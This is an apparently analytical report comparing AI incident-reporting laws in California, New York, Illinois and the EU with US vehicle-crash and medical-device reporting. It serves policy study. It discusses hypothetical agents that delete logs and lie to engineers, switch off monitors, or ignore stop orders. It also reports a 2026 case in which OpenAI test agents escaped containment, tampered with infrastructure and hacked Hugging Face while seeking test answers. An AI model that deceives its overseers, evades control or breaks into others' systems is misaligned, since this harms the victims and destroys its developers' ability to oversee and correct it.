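It is less clear whether a developer must report an injury caused by a model that was working much as usual. In the lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT, the families describe a product that replied to its users, and OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn it at any time. That is probably not a loss of control, even if the model was large enough to be covered. On a broader reading, a developer loses control whenever its model does something harmful that the developer did not intend. Many ordinary product failures would then be reportable if they injured someone, which seems more than the legislators had in mind. Arnold and Llerena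 call loss of control hard to pin down, and the developer has to make the first judgement about whether it has occurred.

A loss of control that somebody stops in time is not reportable under this category. The AI Incident Database could still record it as near harm.

#### Deception of the developer

Suppose an AI agent that writes code inside its developer's laboratory copies files it should not have touched, deletes the logs, and tells the engineers that a disk error destroyed them. The developer must report this only if several conditions are all met.

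A model's deception is reportable only if the model deceived its developer, not just a customer, and did so to subvert controls or monitoring. Giving a false sales figure would not meet the second condition, but deleting the logs of its own actions probably would. Deception during a test designed to elicit such behaviour is exempt. For example, a developer that tests whether a model will switch off its monitor does not have to report that it did. The exemption would not apply if the model did the same in a test of something else or in ordinary work.

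Finally, the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. One developer might say that a few deleted logs have little to do with 50 deaths, while another might say that a model able to hide its actions has moved closer to evading control, one of the behaviours in the definition. Both positions are defensible, and the law has no guidance on choosing between them.

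The word "deceptive" is also difficult to apply. If it refers to a model's intent, a developer would have to distinguish an agent that hides its actions from one that uses every available means to finish its task. Arnold and Llerena object that companies often cannot answer such questions without further investigation, although the purpose of a report is to produce that information. I find this objection persuasive only where reporting is mandatory, because a company that files voluntarily does not need to answer these questions first.

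Lawyers disagree over whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met these conditions.

### The same definition in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's four categories almost word for word. They use the same exclusions and the same thresholds of 50 people, $1 billion and 10^26 operations. In both states, as in California, only large developers face penalties for failing to report. These penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

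The remaining differences mostly concern who is covered. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois leaves out California's wording about the computing power a developer *intends* to use, so a developer in the middle of a training run could argue that Illinois's law doesn't cover it until the run passes 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about smaller models, while New York's text doesn't mention such reports.

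New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly than California's law. It covered any known case of critical harm, as well as incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) described them. An incident did not have to involve deception, so a theft of model weights that had not yet injured anyone might well have qualified. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the broader definition with California's.

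Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. Companies benefit from having only one definition to learn, but if California's definition does not cover an event, the other two states' definitions do not cover it either.

### What the EU AI Act calls a serious incident

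Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

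The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but with a higher threshold for most kinds of harm. That threshold is still much lower than California's for a catastrophic risk, since one death is enough, even without any loss of control.

The outcome concerning fundamental rights has no counterpart in SB 53. A breach can count without causing injury or financial loss, and the text does not say that it must be serious. In principle, one discriminatory rejection of a job applicant could qualify. The wording on infrastructure is stricter, because the disruption must be irreversible. A power cut that engineers reverse within an hour would not qualify, although any death it caused would count separately.

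The duty to report comes from Article 73 for high-risk systems and from Article 55 for the most capable general-purpose models, not from the definition itself.

#### High-risk systems

The AI Act treats two main kinds of system as high-risk. The first kind serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or certain kinds of police work. The second is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A deployer that identifies such an incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

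Article 73 does not require developers to report serious incidents involving any other kind of system, such as an ordinary video generator. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Under the 2026 amendments, providers report directly to the Commission's AI Office when it has exclusive competence over the high-risk system, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains.

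#### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be covered in the EU but not in California.

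The definition is an awkward fit for this duty because the definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 refers to models. If a system such as a chatbot contributes to a death, the provider of the underlying model presumably has to report what it knows. If a thief copies a model's weights and never runs them, no system has malfunctioned, so the definition may not cover the theft.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself. A company that has not signed the Code could still argue that the theft of model weights falls outside Article 3(49).

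### Which duties apply now

As of November 2026, California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The other reporting duties start later.

| Duty | Who must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
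| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with a model in the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: sensitive uses | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

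California's date comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and New York's from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some of its other duties, such as annual audits, start only in 2028, but the section on incident reports gives no later date, so the reporting duty should start on 1 January 2027.

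Federal politics could still change what states require. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the two later dates in the table. According to Abreu Advogados, the other parts of the AI Act that had not yet started to apply generally did so on 2 August 2026. This leaves some doubt about whether providers already have to report incidents under Article 73. They probably do not, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed.

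The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, so the newest models are covered now. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models that people still use may not be covered yet.

### How the laws word causation

Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how closely its model is connected to the harm, and the laws use several phrases for this connection. SB 53 uses "results in" for access to model weights and "causing" for loss of control, but doesn't define either term.

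The US Supreme Court interpreted similar words in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which concerned a federal law that lengthens a drug dealer's sentence if a death "results" from the drug. The user had taken several drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the dealer's heroin. The Court held that the heroin had to be a but-for cause of the death, not just a contributing one. California's courts do not have to read SB 53 in the same way, but if they did, their test would be close to the one that editors use at the AI Incident Database.

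The definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "materially contribute", which is easier to satisfy than a but-for test, under which the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. For example, a group that includes a trained chemist might release a nerve agent after getting expert-level help from a model, and the developer might argue that the chemist would have managed alone. That argument could succeed under a but-for test, but it is weaker against "materially contribute", because the model's help may have been substantial even if the group could have done without it. Trivial help would still not count as a material contribution.

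The EU's "directly or indirectly leads to" is the broadest wording. It covers cases where a person makes the final decision, such as when a doctor relies on software that has misread a scan and the patient dies. Under Article 73, the provider has to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

In California, the duty to report begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that is unsure whether its model caused an injury could claim that it has not yet discovered an incident. New York and Illinois leave less room for this claim, because a developer there must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

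New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. This provision concerns liability and does not change the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that blames a customer for a fatal loss of control would still have to report the death.

### Four invented events under each definition

Four examples show the differences. In the first, face recognition software wrongly matches a man to footage of a shoplifter, and police hold him for two days. In the second, a scammer uses a deepfake video of a finance director to make an employee transfer $25 million. In the third, an agent built on a frontier model keeps running a warehouse's machinery after its operators tell it to stop, and a worker dies. In the fourth, hackers copy the weights of a frontier model, but nobody is known to have used them.

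The table assumes that all the duties are in force and that each event happens where the law in question applies.

| Event | AI Incident Database | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest | Incident | Not reportable: no frontier model and no listed category | Probably reportable under Article 73, if the arrest breached EU law on fundamental rights |
| Deepfake fraud | Incident | Not reportable: a human directed it, and the loss is far below $1 billion | Possibly a serious incident, but reportable only if a model with systemic risk was involved |
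| Fatal loss of control | Incident | Reportable: one death is enough | Reportable under Article 55, and perhaps under Article 73 |
| Stolen weights, no injury | Not an incident, but possibly an issue | Not reportable | Reportable for signatories of the Code of Practice; doubtful for others |

The wrongful arrest might not have to be reported in the EU, because national law governs much of what police may do, and an arrest that breaks national law does not automatically breach an obligation under EU law. The case for a report would be stronger if the police had also processed the man's facial data unlawfully, because EU law protects personal data.

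The deepfake fraud would not be reportable in the three US states even if the scammer had stolen $2 billion, because a person would still have been directing the software. If an AI agent had planned and carried out the fraud without meaningful human oversight, and had taken more than $1 billion in a single incident, the developer of the frontier model behind the agent would have to report it.

If the hackers used the stolen model weights to sabotage an insulin pump and injured a patient, the theft would become reportable in all three states. The AI Incident Database would also record the incident if a public source described it, but would date it to the patient's injury, not the theft.

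## Deadlines, contents and publication of legally required reports

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. The public can't request the report, and may learn of it only through an anonymised annual summary, the first due in 2027. Two older US reporting duties, for vehicle crashes and medical devices, produce records that anyone can download. These records give some idea of what the public could learn from AI incident reports if governments released them.

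### From discovery to the state's portal

Suppose that in the warehouse example, where an agent ignores an order to stop, the worker dies on 1 March and the model's developer works out what happened on 20 March. The developer has until 4 April to report the incident to Cal OES under SB 53's reporting section, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces.

The law doesn't define "discover". One company might count from the day an engineer notices something odd in a log, and another from the day, perhaps weeks later, when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' general counsel to settle the meaning of the word in advance. That is sensible for each company, but two developers with the same facts could then have different deadlines. CalMatters'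 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a state panel has recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours. The starting date would matter even more under the shorter deadline.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be the police or a public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The statute concerns danger that is still ahead, although National Law Review describes the rule as covering incidents that involve death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline therefore applies if the agent is still running the warehouse's machinery, but the worker's death alone does not trigger it if the machinery has stopped for good.

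The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of those require that someone has been hurt, so it usually doesn't cover an agent that is about to injure its first victim. The statute also makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one. This leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has warned the police must still file with Cal OES, so a careful developer would do both.

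#### What the report contains

Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, such as a coding agent in the developer's own laboratory.

The list doesn't include the model's name, the number of victims, the likely cause or what the developer has done in response, although Cal OES could ask for more. It also omits the date of discovery, which is when the deadline starts to run. If the developer in the warehouse example gave only the required items, Cal OES would know that the worker died on 1 March but not whether the report arrived on time.

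A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but the reporting section doesn't require one. This is a weakness in a system with a deadline, since early reports are often wrong, as OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach was.

Some reports may never reach California. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, even if it doesn't require a report to California. A developer can then declare that it will comply with those standards instead. If Cal OES ever makes such a designation, California's totals could fall because companies have started reporting elsewhere. A developer that breaks the federal standards after making this declaration also violates SB 53.

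#### Reports from the public

According to Mondaq, Cal OES gave only contact details in early 2026, before it opened its portal to developers and the public. The public channel could be important because a business that merely uses a frontier model has no duty to report, and the developer may never hear about an accident at a customer's warehouse.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They argue that where knowledge of incidents is scattered, a reporting system needs reports from many kinds of people. They give the example of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, an estimated 91% of which are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.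 Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7% that duplicate reports from other sources.

AI incident reporting is unlikely to come close to 91%, because a bird strike often leaves a mark that a mechanic can find, while a person harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. The bird strike example still supports having more than one reporting channel, since even the air traffic reports that duplicated others often added information.

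Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those sent through California's public channel. The channel is also hard to use well, because a warehouse worker, for example, can describe an accident but can hardly know whether the model's training took more than 10^26 operations or whether its behaviour amounts to a loss of control. The FAA has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, dispatchers and flight attendants. Even without separate programmes, Cal OES could ask members of the public only for what they saw and make the legal classification itself.

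### Who can read a report, and who can punish its absence

Once Cal OES receives a report, its staff have to decide how urgent it is and who else needs to know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats this sorting as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. The law allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security.

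SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot get them through a public records request. CalMatters reported in 2025 that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account, and the section doesn't make the existence of a report secret.

The law protects summaries of risk assessments more tightly. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Amendments to the bill removed these internal risk assessments from public disclosure and replaced them with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state may therefore hold a summary of a developer's assessment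 of a danger before any incident occurs, but outsiders will normally have no way to compare the assessment with the incident afterwards.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) shows that the amount depends on how severe the violation is and that only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. Large frontier developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. These companies probably worry more about reputational damage and other lawsuits than about the fine.

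The Attorney General also cannot sue over an unreported incident that nobody outside the company has heard of, so the law's whistleblower protections matter more than the size of the fine. Unlike an injured member of the public, a protected employee can sue the company herself if it retaliates.

No filing under SB 53, and no count of filings, appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The closest thing to an official disclosure came at a hearing on 10 August, when a Cal OES deputy director said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statement does not show how many reports Cal OES has received about other incidents, but the number could well be zero, given how narrow the law's definition of a reportable incident is.

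### What the annual summaries will contain

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The section does not expressly require Cal OES to publish the report, but the public should be able to obtain it, because the exemption from records requests covers the underlying incident reports, not the yearly summary.

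Each summary covers the incidents that Cal OES has *reviewed* since the previous summary. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026, its report is due by 4 January 2027, and Cal OES would probably count the incident in the following year's summary. A rise from one summary to the next could therefore mean that more incidents happened, that developers discovered more old ones, or that Cal OES worked through a backlog. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if Cal OES also gave the dates of the incidents, which the law doesn't require.

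Keeping developers anonymous will also be difficult, because few companies train models of this size. If a summary mentioned one death after a loss of control in a warehouse, anyone who had read about the accident in the news could probably name the developer. Cal OES may therefore leave out the details that make a summary useful, such as the type of model and the setting.

### Deadlines in New York, Illinois and the EU

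New York allows much less time than California. From January 2027, a frontier developer there must report a critical safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing or reasonably believing that it has occurred. Illinois's deadline also runs from reasonable belief. Developers that operate in both New York and California will probably send the same report to both states, so New York's deadline may in practice replace California's for the largest companies.

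The EU sets different deadlines for different harms. The table gives the main ones.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
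| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The 15 days under Article 73 are a maximum, since the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. SB 53's reporting section has no comparable rule about preserving evidence.

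Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, sets no fixed number of days for reporting. Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have committed to reporting disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and most other serious harm within 15. They send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This seems a better way to combine speed with accuracy than California's optional amendment, because the authority hears early and the developer has to correct what it got wrong.

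The AI Act binds the authorities to confidentiality and, like California's law, doesn't require them to publish individual reports.

### Vehicle crash reports

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order on crashes involving two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems*, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under certain conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

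A company must report a crash, whatever the cause, if it was serious enough and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For example, if a delivery van runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the company may have to report it. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the driver took over, or the system switched itself off, a moment before impact.

This trigger avoids much of the difficulty with SB 53, which requires a developer to judge whether its model caused an injury before it knows whether it must report. A car's logs normally show whether the system was on, and NHTSA can ask for them. But the data include many crashes to which automation did not contribute, so a simple total is a poor measure of how well the systems drive.

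Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The original order allowed one day. Companies with automated driving systems also report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. Comparisons of totals before and after June 2025 have to allow for these changes.

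#### What the crash totals leave out

NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla reported 273 (70%), and 130 involving automated driving systems, of which Waymo reported 62. NHTSA has since updated the files regularly, and they now hold several thousand reports.

Tesla's 70% share didn't show that its cars were more dangerous than other makers' cars. Tesla had many vehicles with the technology on the road, and those vehicles automatically send crash data to the company. Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about, and one that doesn't receive data automatically may learn of a crash only if the owner complains or the police contact it. NHTSA warns users about this difference. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles have driven, so nobody can calculate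 a crash rate from the files alone.

The files also contain duplicates. A car's manufacturer, the supplier of its driving system and the operator of the fleet may each have to report the same crash, and each may later send an updated version. NHTSA includes identifiers for linking these reports, but a researcher who only counts rows will overcount the crashes.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla has routinely claimed confidentiality for all three. Without them, readers can learn that a Tesla hit a fixed object on a motorway, but not which software was running or what happened in the seconds before the crash.

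NHTSA's experience with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why regulators also have to check the reports they receive. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA met their deadline but left out the dragging, the part of the crash for which the robotaxi was most clearly responsible. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later that year it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

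#### What researchers found in the crash data

The data become much more useful when combined with the missing mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.14 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) combined Waymo's reports under the order with the distance its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. It found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities.

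The researchers worked for Waymo, and outsiders have to rely on the company for the mileage. But they can check the list of crashes, because the crash reports are public. The figure for human drivers is less certain, since people often don't report minor crashes to the police, and the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. It concluded that vehicles with automation were generally less likely to crash in similar conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely while turning.

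That result gives engineers a reason to check whether low light interferes with the sensors. It is weaker as a measure of safety because the study started with crashes and had no data on how far each group had driven in each condition. The study also combined vehicles that drive themselves with vehicles that only assist a driver, and the two types may fail for different reasons.

### Medical device reports

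The FDA has collected reports on medical devices for decades, including devices that contain AI. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after it becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if the malfunction happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths.

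Unlike NHTSA's trigger, this one requires some judgement about causation, but "may have contributed" is a low threshold. This trigger also covers malfunctions that have harmed nobody, which SB 53 almost entirely excludes. For example, if software misplaces a tumour on a scan and the radiologist notices the error, the manufacturer may still have to report it.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Most become searchable in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA warns that a report is not evidence that the device caused the outcome, and that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, unverified or biased. Users also can't calculate how common a problem is, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used.

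Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets and information that could identify patients. One event may appear several times because the manufacturer, the hospital and the patient can all report it. The database has no simple marker for AI, so researchers first have to match its device names with the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices.

#### What researchers found in the device reports

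Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, found 266 events in MAUDE between 2015 and October 2021 that involved devices with machine learning. About 16% involved harm to a patient, and two-thirds involved a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the data that went into the device, such as a poor-quality image, contributed to 82% of events. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

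The 7% amounts to about 19 events, so the comparison rests on few cases. It may also partly reflect what people report. A hospital that misreads a device's output has little reason to report it unless a patient is hurt, whereas a manufacturer has to report many malfunctions even if no one is hurt. But the study does show that a device can fail its patients while its algorithm works as designed. A narrower reporting duty would have hidden this, and a database limited to serious injuries would have left out most of these events.

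In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is not good enough for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A reporting system designed for broken hardware is poorly suited to a model that gradually becomes less accurate as its patients change, because the results on any single day may not look like a malfunction.

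The public data also let outsiders check whether companies obey the rules. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months. Many of the others had missing or unusable dates. This analysis was possible because the FDA's reports record when the manufacturer learned of the event. SB 53 does not require the equivalent date, so it may be impossible to check AI developers in the same way, even with access to every report.

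### Confidentiality against publication

The three main arguments for keeping AI incident reports confidential are that companies will be more candid, attackers will learn less, and competitors will not get trade secrets.

#### Candour

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of reporting systems, helping people learn from failures and holding someone accountable for them. Few systems achieve both, because the goals call for opposite designs. For instance, if a voluntary system sends reports straight to an agency that imposes fines, the companies with the most to report will stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals.

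SB 53 combines learning with enforcement. Singer and colleagues describe its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the Attorney General, who alone can sue developers for penalties, can also pass on their reports, and the reporting section does not bar the use of a report against the company that filed it. Keeping reports from the press therefore removes only part of a developer's reason to be guarded, and its lawyers will still write the "short and plain statement" with a future lawsuit in mind.

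The argument that secrecy encourages candour is also weaker where the law requires the report. The developer has to file either way, so publication would mainly affect how much the report includes. A longer list of required contents could address that more directly than confidentiality does. The argument is stronger for voluntary reports, such as those about near misses or smaller models, because a company can decide not to send them.

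#### Security and trade secrets

A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone reproduce the escape. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details until the developer has fixed the weakness, but usually not a reason to keep them secret permanently. Software companies already handle vulnerabilities this way. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the details are published after a fix is available. Some AI failures may have no complete fix, so a regulator would sometimes have to withhold the technique for much longer while still disclosing that an incident happened.

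Deciding whether to publish trade secrets is harder, because companies and the public may want the same information for different reasons. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for crash data that the agency had withheld. Tesla argued in 2025 that releasing the data would let competitors assess how well each version of its hardware and software worked. That may be true, but drivers would also want this information when deciding whether to trust the latest version. Companies have a stronger case for withholding details of how a system works, such as its training methods, than for withholding how often it fails.

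#### Outside checking and learning across companies

The strongest evidence for publishing reports comes from those the FDA once withheld from the public. For years it let some manufacturers file certain device reports as summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019, Kaiser Health News) found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this separate system since 2016. In 2016, manufacturers publicly reported fewer than 100 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden system, so a surgeon who checked the public database would have seen about 1% of the total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released millions of the old reports.

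The FDA had these reports, but surgeons choosing a stapler needed the information too, so a regulator's access to data is not a full substitute for publication. A journalist noticed what the agency had not made visible. The incomplete public record made the staplers look much safer than they were.

Other developers have a similar need. If one company's agent deletes its logs to hide what it did, engineers elsewhere would want to test their own agents for the same behaviour. SB 53's list of possible recipients does not include other developers, so they would have to learn about the incident from the company involved, the press or an annual summary that may leave out the useful details. Wei and Heim treat *information sharing* and *information disclosure* as separate things an authority can do with a report, so regulators could circulate a technical warning among developers without publishing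 it.

They also treat the reporter's anonymity as a separate choice from what happens to the report afterwards. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, for example, pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details and puts many of the accounts in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involved a crime or an accident.

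This model would be harder to apply to frontier AI, because removing a company's name would often not hide its identity. Thousands of pilots could have described a confusing runway, but only a handful of companies could have reported an agent escaping from a laboratory. Cal OES could still publish how many reports it received, how many fell into each of the four categories and how long developers took to file them. None of the three arguments for confidentiality gives much reason to withhold those figures, except perhaps when the counts are so small that they point to one company.

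## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face in both kinds of record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, so it had switched off safeguards that its public products have. It had not asked them to attack another company, but according to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to their test.

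By default, the AI Incident Database's guide does not count failures confined to testing as incidents, but this one reached an outside company, so an editor could easily have accepted it. It is much less clear whether California law required OpenAI to report it.

### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. The journalists Metz and Stone, summarising OpenAI's report of 26 August, write that the agents had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Around the same time, the agents began finding Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI considers unrelated to the later breach. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

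Hugging Face later traced the agents' activity to 9–13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not name a developer. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. California says in a lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In Metz and Stone's summary, the first alert was triggered by agents tampering with OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a separate matter. Both accounts could be true if the alert started an investigation and Hugging Face's information then showed OpenAI where else to look. The order matters legally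 because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI knew by 21 July, so if the attack was reportable, its report was due no later than 5 August.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent account on the same day as OpenAI's report. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the aftermath. Their account is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and its response to them.

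### A database entry on three dates

The table applies the AI Incident Database's editorial rules to what the public knew on each date. The titles are illustrations.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Autonomous AI agent reportedly breached Hugging Face | OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face | No change |
| Date | 16 July, unless a source dates the intrusion | 16 July, unless a source dates the intrusion | The day in July when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
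| Alleged developer | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Alleged deployer | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Alleged harmed parties | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Implicated systems | Autonomous AI agents | GPT-5.6 Sol; an unreleased OpenAI model | No change |
| Main source reports | Hugging Face's statement | OpenAI's statement added | OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood report added |

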